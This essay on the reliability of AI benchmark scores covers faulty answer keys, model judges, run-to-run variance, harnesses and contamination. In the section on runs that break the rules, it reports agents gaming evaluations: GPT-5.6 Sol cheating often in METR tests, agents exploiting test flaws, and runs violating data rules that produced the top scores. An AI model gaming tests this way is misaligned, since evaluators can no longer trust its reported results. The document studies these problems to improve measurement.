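A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but it is calculated as if the grading were correct. If some of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, adding more tasks of the same quality makes the score more precise but not more accurate.

### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose that 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and that the grader rejects correct work on those tasks. A system that gets 90% of the tasks right then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks a system gets right and *e* is the share of wrong reference answers, the score is

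*p*(1 − *e*).

Gaps between systems shrink by the same factor. Two systems that are right on 90% and 80% of tasks score 81% and 72%, so the gap is nine points instead of ten. Smaller gaps take more tasks to detect. Comparing systems with true success rates of 50% and 60% takes about 385 separate tasks per system with a perfect answer key and about 480 with this one.

The damage is greatest near the top of the scale:

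| Tasks the system gets right | Score | Share of its marked failures that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |

Most of a weak system's marked failures are real mistakes, but five out of six for the strongest system in the table are caused by bad answer keys. Anyone who studies those failures to learn what the strongest system can't do will mostly be studying errors in the benchmark. The scores also understate its lead over its nearest rival, which is right 90% of the time. It makes a fifth as many mistakes as that rival, but judging by the scores, it makes about three-fifths as many.

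The formula assumes that errors in the answer key are unrelated to what a system finds hard, and that no system gives the same wrong answer as the key. A system that has seen the key, or that makes the same mistake as the question's author, gains points on tasks where the key is wrong. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that solves every task correctly scores 90%, so a score of 95% would be a reason to look for leaked answers.

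### The FrontierMath revision

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counts a problem as faulty if its statement is fatally ambiguous or if the answer key or the program that checks answers contains a mistake. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before it released new scores.

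The corrected version followed a month later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. Together, these are 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The share of faulty problems was slightly lower in Tier 4, at 19 of 50, or 38%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Some may not have changed any marks, since a solver can guess an assumption that the author forgot to state. The share of problems on which the old version rejected correct work is therefore probably below 42%. After the revision, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar.

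It is harder to say how much the corrections alone raised the scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. A score of 35% is about 18 of 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 solved those 18 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would score 30 of 43, or 70%. If it solved the corrected problems only as often as the others, it would score about 58%. So the corrections probably explain a good part of the rise, and different run settings or chance explain the rest.

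GPT-6 Astra's later score of 97.6% is evidence that few errors remain in Tier 4, since wrong answers in its answer key would have lowered the score.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the official answers were wrong. It then checked the questions using AI analysis and human review. About 29% had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

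A forum thread titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the exam's organisers ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. The two figures may differ because "misleading" is a broader standard than "wrong", and because obscure facts are hard to settle. For example, one dispute in the thread is about what snakeflies eat in New Zealand. An objector says that no records of their diet there can exist because nobody has ever found a snakefly in the country. But an encyclopedia of insects says that people introduced snakeflies there around 1900 and that they failed to become established, so somebody could have recorded what they ate.

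*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the only audit of the whole exam. It divided each of the 2,500 questions into the problem, the final answer and the rationale (the question writer's worked solution), and checked each part. A problem counted as valid if it was consistent and gave enough information to determine the answer, and an answer if it was correct, including its units and format. Outside experts judged every part, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. If a question had a repairable fault, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

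The audit kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the rationale, which isn't scored, and others fixed notation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain aren't all wrong. The changes in models' scores give a better estimate of the errors that matter. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on questions whose problem or answer changed, and 9.95 points on the full set of text questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set (9.95/38.0). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So roughly a quarter of the text questions had a fault in the problem or the answer that the auditors could fix, not counting any faults among the uncertain ones.

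The errors didn't affect all models equally. On the faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 19.0% to 14.4% when graded against the original answers, but GPT-5.2 led by 52.5% to 48.9% with the corrected ones. On the full set, Gemini stayed in first place, but the corrections reduced its lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. The simple formula predicts that correcting the answers would widen the gap. Gemini may have repeated the authors' mistakes more often, or it may have seen more of the published answers in training, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

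These gains may be somewhat overstated. Experts made the final decisions, but the questions they rechecked were selected partly based on the models' attempts, and models also proposed repairs. This procedure is more likely to catch an error in the key when the models disagree with it than when they make the same mistake, which biases the corrected key towards the models' answers. The auditors also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested.

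Both the number and the kind of faults vary by field. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage, the auditors judged 38% of the answers wrong and accepted almost all of the rest. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't tell whether two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were right. A suitable specialist has to check those answers before anyone can correct them, and until then it would be safer to leave those questions out of the score.

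Some corrections are themselves open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by letting a second model draft the text. The main model accepts each drafted word with probability

min(1, *P*(main) / *P*(draft)),

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the models assign to the word. The question asks how often the main model accepts a word if both models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware computes the two probabilities in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives. Theirs is the better answer to a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who had measured the rate on a real machine could defend the original.

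### Why expert reviewers miss these errors

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers didn't require them to check fully whether the answer was right. In that time, a reviewer can see that a question is clear and looks difficult. To find a wrong answer, a reviewer usually has to solve the problem independently, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. A reviewer who reads the author's solution first can easily accept a mistake in it. Peer review at journals and conferences has the same problem. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, notes that even conscientious reviewers can miss important errors in logic, mathematics or the reporting of experiments.

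More careful human review probably missed errors too. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 FrontierMath problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. If these were eight different problems, the error rate was 23%, with an interval of 12% to 39%. Even the top of that interval is below the 42% that Epoch AI eventually addressed, though the definitions may differ.

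AI systems have become useful for auditing benchmarks because they can attempt every question many times at little cost. If strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should check the question again. The models' stated confidence is a weaker sign of a faulty question. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

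### When tests replace the answer key

Coding benchmarks usually run a program against a set of tests instead of comparing it with a stored answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix faults in real software. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

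Tests can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified's tests let some incorrect solutions pass, so the benchmark is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. They also found that agents could pass some τ-bench tasks by listing every possible answer. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to websites had broken the grading and made agents look worse than they were. A benchmark that is sound at release can therefore deteriorate even if nobody edits it.

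### PaperBench and its model judge

A research project rarely ends in one number that a program can compare with an answer key. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was an early attempt to grade projects in detail. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and must reproduce the results by writing its own code, without using the code that the paper's authors published.

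The rubric for each paper is a tree, written with the help of one of the paper's authors. The aim of reproducing the paper's contributions is at the top. The main experiments are below it, and they divide into smaller and smaller parts until each one is a criterion that a grader can mark as met or not. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these criteria, an average of about 416 each. The grader uses some to check whether the code is correct, some to check whether it runs, and some to check whether the results match those in the paper.

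After the agent finishes, its program runs from the beginning on a new machine, so the agent can't simply copy the paper's numbers into its report. A language model then marks each criterion at the bottom of the tree. The score of every part above is the weighted average of the parts below it, up to the top. Suppose an experiment has three parts: code with a weight of 2, execution with a weight of 1 and matching results with a weight of 1. If an agent's code is correct and runs but gives different results, the experiment's score is

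(2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 75%.

OpenAI compared the judge's grades with human grades of the same attempts, and its best judge reached an F1 of 0.83. The highest-scoring agent at release, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, researchers who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same subset. These models are now long out of date.

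An F1 of 0.83 sounds reassuring, but the effect of the remaining errors depends on their direction. Let *s* be the judge's chance of passing a criterion that the agent met, and *f* its chance of passing one that the agent didn't meet. If the agent meets a share *p* of equally weighted criteria, its expected score is

*f* + *p*(*s* − *f*).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of the criteria an agent meets (*s* = 0.9) and 10% of those it doesn't (*f* = 0.1). An agent that meets 60% of the criteria then scores 58%, but one that meets 14% scores 21%, about 1.5 times its true score. Wrong answer keys distort high scores most, while a lenient judge distorts low scores most, and agents on long research projects have mostly had low scores. Averaging over hundreds of criteria largely cancels random errors but not consistent leniency, so builders should report *s* and *f* separately.

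### Grading against a hidden paper

Agents in PaperBench can see the paper, so departing from its method is usually a mistake. A departure is much harder to judge in *ResearchClawBench*, where the agent can't see the paper. The benchmark has 40 tasks, four in each of ten fields. Experts chose papers with a clear question, accessible data and research value, and collected background literature for the agent. Other experts checked the tasks.

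One astronomy task is to work out what black hole measurements imply about a hypothetical type of very light particle. The rubric gives a weight of 0.20 to reading in and summarising the measurements correctly, and 0.30 to identifying which particle masses they exclude. Another criterion covers limits on how strongly the particles interact. Each criterion also lists technical keywords for the judge to check.

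The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which grades the final report on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the report's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means it is better. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. Claude Opus 4.7 in a simpler harness averaged 20.7. The best scores on each task from any of the 17 models in that harness average only 26.5.

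These scores are harder to interpret than PaperBench's because the main text gives no figure for how often the judge, GPT-5.1, agrees with expert graders. A judge from OpenAI might favour agents that use OpenAI's models, although Claude took the top places. Agreement with experts matters most for scores above 50, because the judge has to decide that a new analysis is stronger than a published study, which is much harder than checking whether a report contains a certain curve.

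The target papers are also less well hidden than the design suggests. In one cosmology task, the data file includes the best-fit values from the target paper's tables. Another task's objective states its target paper's final value for the expansion rate of the universe. An agent that copies such a number could get credit for a calculation it never did. Astronomy is one of the two highest-scoring fields for most agents, but with four tasks per field this could easily be a coincidence.

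The benchmark gives a good argument for detailed rubrics. It also rates reports on general qualities, and the agents did much better on these. Claude Code's reports averaged 76.4 for professionalism, more than three times its rubric score. A grader who judged the reports only by how professional they looked would have missed most of their faults.

### What a rubric misses

Scientists can often answer the same question in several ways. *ResearchClawBench* sorts the agents' failures into six types, and one of the most common is "experiment design mismatch", meaning the agent's protocol, data processing, comparison or validation differs from the target paper's. Many of these differences were probably real mistakes, but a sound design that the target paper's authors hadn't thought of would also fit the definition.

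In one quantum computing task, for example, the agent had to estimate how faithfully a quantum computer carried out random circuits. The best agent, OpenClaw, scored 27.45. It found the main trend, that fidelity falls as circuits get deeper, and got 40 and 47 out of 50 on the two criteria closest to this. It lost most of its marks because it omitted several further checks, including a model that predicts fidelity from the number of operations. The low score may well be fair, because a physicist would want some independent check of the result. But the rubric requires the particular checks that the paper used, so an agent with a different convincing check would still lose points.

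The designers anticipated this objection. They treat the paper as a reference study, not an answer key, and allow scores above 50 so that better work can score higher than the original. This is only partly convincing, because the criteria still come from one paper's results, and an agent can score above 50 only by doing better at what the paper did. The designers also argue that without a reference, a grader can't distinguish real progress from plausible but unsupported claims. This argument is strong, since the professionalism ratings show how good an unsound report can look. The designers concede that assessing truly new conclusions will need more reliable methods than rubrics based on existing papers.

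A builder could test how serious the problem is by asking experts to solve some of the tasks without seeing the target paper, then grading their work with the same rubric. If competent independent work scored 35, for example, an agent's score of 21.5 would look much better than it does next to a target of 50.

Rubrics also measure importance poorly. The weights reflect how much the rubric's writers thought each part mattered within one paper. In the PaperBench example, an agent earned 75% for an experiment without reproducing its result. That score is reasonable as a measure of engineering progress, but a scientist who needed to know whether the finding holds would learn little from it. *ResearchClawBench* deals with importance by selecting papers with research value before the agent starts. This ensures that the questions are worth asking, but it gives the agent no chance to show that it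 can recognise such a question or notice that an unexpected result matters more than the planned one.

The reference paper can also be wrong. An agent that finds an error in the original analysis and reports the correct result will fail the criteria that depend on the error, unless the judge has been told about it or detects it. The answer-key formula applies here too, with *e* as the share of mistaken findings.

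Human referees can accept a valid proof even when it differs from the author's. First Proof, a test of AI systems on hard mathematical problems, uses two or three referees per problem, depending on its difficulty. According to Harvard FAS, they give one of four grades: essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or rejected. For the middle grades, they record whether the flaw is mathematical or a lack of proper citations. Refereeing takes so much expert time that the second round had only ten problems. Referees can also disagree, so their grades need checking as much as grades given by a model.

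### What builders should publish

A benchmark's documentation should describe how reviewers checked the answers, because "reviewed by experts" can mean anything from a few minutes' reading to several days' work. The most useful details are how long reviewers spent on each task, whether they solved it before seeing the author's solution, and what happened when they disagreed.

Builders should also estimate how many errors remain. They can draw tasks at random, have specialists solve them independently, and report the share with a fault. If five of 100 tasks are faulty, the 95% confidence interval is 2% to 11%, which is precise enough to tell readers whether a score of 90% is close to the ceiling. Checking only the tasks where models disagree with the answer key finds errors efficiently, but it misses errors the models also make and gives no estimate of the total. Builders should report wrong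 answers, ambiguous problems and harmless slips separately, since a single figure such as 42% or 29% could cover any mix of the three.

For open-ended work, builders should publish the judge's agreement with human graders, showing false passes and false failures separately. They should measure agreement on reports from several developers' models and on valid work that differs from the reference. A judge that does well on ordinary attempts may do badly on unusual ones, which matter most for claims about discovery. The figures apply only to the judge tested, so builders need to measure them again if they replace it with a newer model.

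Readers need a way to report errors, and each corrected version of a benchmark needs a version number and a list of changes. Epoch AI publishes such a list for FrontierMath and keeps the old version available. Builders should rerun a few older models on each new version, because otherwise people can mistake higher scores from a corrected answer key for progress in AI.

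## What must be held fixed for scores to be comparable?

Even with the same tasks and a perfect answer key, two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to ability. One agent may have had a lucky run, more time or money, or a better harness, or it may have seen the answers beforehand or broken the rules. Repeated runs average out luck, but evaluators have to keep everything else the same or state how it differed.

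### Chance between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. The hardware can still round numbers slightly differently each time, and one changed word early in a run can lead the agent to take different steps afterwards. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of these improvements are probably due to chance.

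Chance therefore affects a score twice, through the choice of tasks and through the runs. Miller separates the two. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / (*nK*).

The between-task variance measures how much the system's true success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much the result on a single task changes from run to run. For pass-or-fail tasks, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the system's mean score, so the total is 0.25 for a system with a mean score of 50%.

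Suppose that the between-task variance is 0.10, the within-task variance is 0.15, and the evaluator can afford 100 runs:

- 100 tasks, once each: √(0.10/100 + 0.15/100) = 5.0 points
- 20 tasks, five times each: √(0.10/20 + 0.15/100) = 8.1 points

Repeating the 20 tasks endlessly couldn't reduce the standard error below 7.1 points, because the first term doesn't depend on *K*. A run on a new task improves the estimate of ability more than another run on an old one. But a new research task can take an expert days to write, while another run needs only computing time.

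Repeated runs make a benchmark more reliable. If a second laboratory repeats the evaluation on the same 100 tasks, only variation between runs contributes to the standard error, which is 3.9 points with one run per task and 1.7 points with five.

Repeated runs also make comparisons more precise. When two systems take the same tasks, they share most of the luck in the choice of tasks, but the luck in their runs is independent. If both systems have the variances above and their true success rates across the tasks have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between their scores has a between-task variance of 0.02 and a within-task variance of 0.30. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 points with one run per task and 2.8 with five. Getting the same improvement with single runs would require 400 tasks.

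### How consistent are agents?

A system that scores 50% might solve the same half of the tasks on every run, or it might solve each task on half of its runs. Distinguishing these cases requires running each task more than once, and systems vary a lot in how consistent they are. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on business planning problems, *AgentLens* (2026) on programming work, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) on everyday computer use.

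| System | Source | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 53% | 16% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 76% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.1 | *AgentLens* | 5 | 97% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *cua-speedrun* | 5 | 88% | 84% |

Only two of Astra's 50 tasks had mixed results across runs, so more runs would add almost no information. DeepSeek V4 Pro had mixed results on 33 of 107 tasks. An evaluator can repeat a small pilot to estimate the within-task variance, then choose *K*, the number of runs per task, so that this variance divided by *K* is small compared with the between-task variance.

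The relevant column depends on who checks the work. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can use the "at least once" figure, because failed attempts are easy to discard. If nobody will check a researcher's analysis, the "every time" figure is closer to what the researcher needs.

Scores on research projects can vary even more between runs than scores on these tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put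 the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study covers only one task, but many benchmarks of long projects rely on one to three runs.

### ResearchGym and the best of three

ResearchGym (Garikaparthi and colleagues, February 2026) uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, scoring programs and older methods but removes the paper's new method, so the agent has to invent its own. An agent based on GPT-5 had three runs per paper, each limited to 12 hours and $10 in model fees. The agent's result is its score divided by the removed method's score, so 1 means that it matched the paper.

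The average run scored 0.39, and the best of three scored 0.76. On a paper about processing materials science text, one run scored 0.49 and the other two produced no valid result. A reader who saw only the best run would not know that the agent usually failed.

Even 0.76 is below the average for the strongest older methods, which is about 0.95 on this scale according to the published results. On four of the five papers, the unchanged older method would have scored higher than the best of the agent's three attempts. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older method, and it did 27% better than the paper on one measure and 13% worse on the other.

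The best run also improves with more attempts, even if the system doesn't change. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. So a best-of-ten score for one system isn't comparable with a best-of-three score for another.

Keeping the best of several runs is still a good way to use an agent if the user can tell which run is best. In the flight study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the best of three attempts using one set of flights and scored it on another set that the agents never saw. This reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, even though three runs were far too few to rank the agents. A benchmark can report a best-of-several score if it uses separate data for choosing and scoring and gives every system the same number of attempts.

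### When noise looks like progress

An agent that keeps the best result so far can appear to improve because of measurement noise alone. Suppose it tries 650 changes to a program, none of which affects its speed, and random variation in the measured running time has a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of the 650 will look about 0.9% faster than the original.

METR (2026) saw this happen in a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In July, METR published results for six AI models that had each started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. They had one long run each and could spend up to $10,000 per run.

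METR wanted to estimate what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes a human about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates.

All the agents seemed to make progress. METR then remeasured their solutions, with at least 40 runs for each claimed improvement. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with a horizon of about zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real improvement of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had about 1% and $2,300. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the exact target.

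The horizons are rough estimates. If a 1% improvement costs a human $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 and GPT-5.5's to $160, which reverses their order. At $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. Each model also had only one run, so the test can't establish that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the results don't cover the strongest models. Other evaluators should copy the remeasurement even if they doubt the horizon, because measuring the final solution again removes the advantage it gained from being picked for a lucky result.

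### Time, money and hardware

METR defines a horizon because agents have tended to do well on small budgets and fall behind people on large ones, as they did in RE-Bench. A score at one budget therefore doesn't predict the score at another. In ResearchGym, another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the GPT-5 agent's best runs. On the speedrun, newer models such as Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. A low spending limit would have hidden part of their advantage, so a curve of score against cost is more informative than a single score.

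Dollar budgets can also be misleading. ResearchGym's $10 limit covers only model fees, while METR's $10,000 includes renting processors for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Costs also differ by harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider discounted repeated text in pi but rarely did so in Claude Code. At those prices, a $10 budget covers 125 runs in pi and five in Claude Code.

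Hardware limits can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the score was six points higher. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but didn't help the agent solve significantly more tasks. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that needed more resources, and it solved tasks it had previously failed.

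Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads below three points until readers know the conditions matched. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0.

### Harness

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test research, but the player has to explore, form theories and test them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

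The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With no extra reasoning, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises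 old moves.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its models are trained with them and customers use them. ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both scores. Both arguments have merit, but a common harness is only partly fair, since discarding the reasoning does the most harm to models trained to rely on it. I'd use the common harness to compare models and each company's own harness to find out what the best available system can do. The second kind of score measures the model and harness together, and Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench scores this way, by model and agent.

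Comparisons are hard to interpret when several conditions change at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness, which averaged 0.62, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which averaged 0.24. Both agents used a different model and harness from the original GPT-5 agent, had twice its time and money, and had only one result per task. Nobody can tell from the scores which of these differences made Codex score higher than the GPT-5 agent.

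### Runs that break the rules

Some agents get a high score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and the choice can matter more than the model. METR (2026) met this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness:

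| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally uses the first rule but considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most.

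For benchmarks of research ability, the best default is to score a run that used a forbidden method as a failure, since its result doesn't show whether the model can do the research. To find that out, an evaluator has to fix the flaw that allowed the forbidden method and run the task again. On the speedrun, METR moved the timing and scoring out of the agents' reach after it saw cheating in early versions. Scores from before such a fix aren't comparable with later ones.

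Rare violations can account for most of the top scores in a report of best results. In the flight study, only ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 and hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages. At that rate, there is a 48% chance that at least one of 20 runs breaks the rules, and that run may well score highest. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every program for violations, including those with ordinary scores. If evaluators inspect only suspiciously good runs, they will miss violations that didn't produce high scores and underestimate how often runs break the rules.

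### Earlier sight of the answers

A system may have seen a benchmark's answers in its training data or may find them online during the test. If it has seen a share *l* of the answers and always gets those tasks right, a true success rate of *p* becomes a score of

*p* + *l*(1 − *p*).

A system with a true success rate of 30% scores 44% if 20% of the answers have leaked and it gets all of those tasks right. Weak systems gain the most from leaks, so scores move closer together if all the systems have seen the same answers.

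METR first had its speedrun agents start from a record from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote that it would apply improvements people had found since, so METR left those runs out of its main results and switched to the March 2026 record. It also asked each model about later records, and none could name any. This check is useful but not conclusive, because GPT-5.5 had made changes very similar to later human ones in the discarded runs without mentioning them. METR couldn't tell whether it had remembered or reinvented them. The later start also has a drawback, since other agents had already contributed to the March 2026 record and may have found the easy improvements.

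New tasks keep models from relying on memory for a while. Garikaparthi and colleagues used 2025 papers that were probably published after the tested models' training data was collected. They limited web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers. But newer models may have trained on those papers, so a higher score from one of them could reflect memory as much as better research.

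Tasks stay useful for longer if they are kept secret. ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks but keeps back a "semi-private" set and a fully private one. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so it has to send those tasks to the companies that run the models. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some risk of exposure remains. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on these two sets. A set that never leaves the organisers' computers is safer, but companies are unlikely to hand over their best models to be tested there.

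Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and its hardest tier was in use for almost a year before Epoch AI corrected errors in it, some of which outsiders might have noticed sooner.

It also matters who holds the answers. OpenAI keeps more than half of GeneBench-Pro's problems private, and its models lead the ranking. This doesn't imply that anyone misused the answers, but readers have to trust OpenAI that nobody did, except on the problems that Artificial Analysis can test independently. It would probably be best for an independent organisation to hold the private tasks, let outside specialists audit a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish tasks when it retires them.

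Comparing scores on public and private tasks can reveal leaks, and Humanity's Last Exam describes plans to do this, but the test is weak for small benchmarks. If 100 tasks are split at random into public and private halves, and a system that scores around 50% attempts each task once, a leak would have to create a gap of about 28 percentage points between the halves to have a good chance of being detected.

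### What a score report must state

Readers can judge whether two scores are comparable if each report states:

1. The exact model, its reasoning effort, the harness and its version, and the tools the agent could use.
2. The benchmark version, the dates of the runs, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task.
3. The average over all runs and the spread between them, with any best-of-*K* score reported separately.
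4. The limits on time, money and hardware, which costs they include, and how much the agent actually spent.
5. The definition of a rule violation, the share of runs with one, and the score with those runs counted as failures and with them left out.
6. The end date of the model's training data, the date when the answers became public, and who holds any private ones.

A summary of the main ResearchGym result could read: "GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, in the developers' own harness, averaged 0.39 over five tasks with three runs each. Each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 in model fees. The best of the three runs averaged 0.76, and the strongest existing methods averaged about 0.95."

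## When can expert impressions be trusted?

Many people choose a model without reading a score report, by trying it on a few problems of their own and deciding whether they like the answers. This is called vibes-based evaluation, which means judging a system from informal impressions, without a fixed sample of tasks or stated criteria. By 2024 the word "vibe" was appearing in the titles of research papers such as VibeCheck, which measured differences in character between models.

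Experts also make vibes-based evaluations, as when a physicist spends an afternoon with a model and decides that it reasons like a second-year student. Such impressions are good for finding faults and noticing large differences between systems. They are poor evidence of how often a system succeeds or which of two similar systems is better, unless somebody decides in advance what the experts will look at and how they will judge it.

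### How people test models by feel

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had found a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They found that users differ in both what they test and how they judge it. One programmer might ask for a fix to a large program and want ready-to-use code, while another might ask for an explanation and want it to be short.

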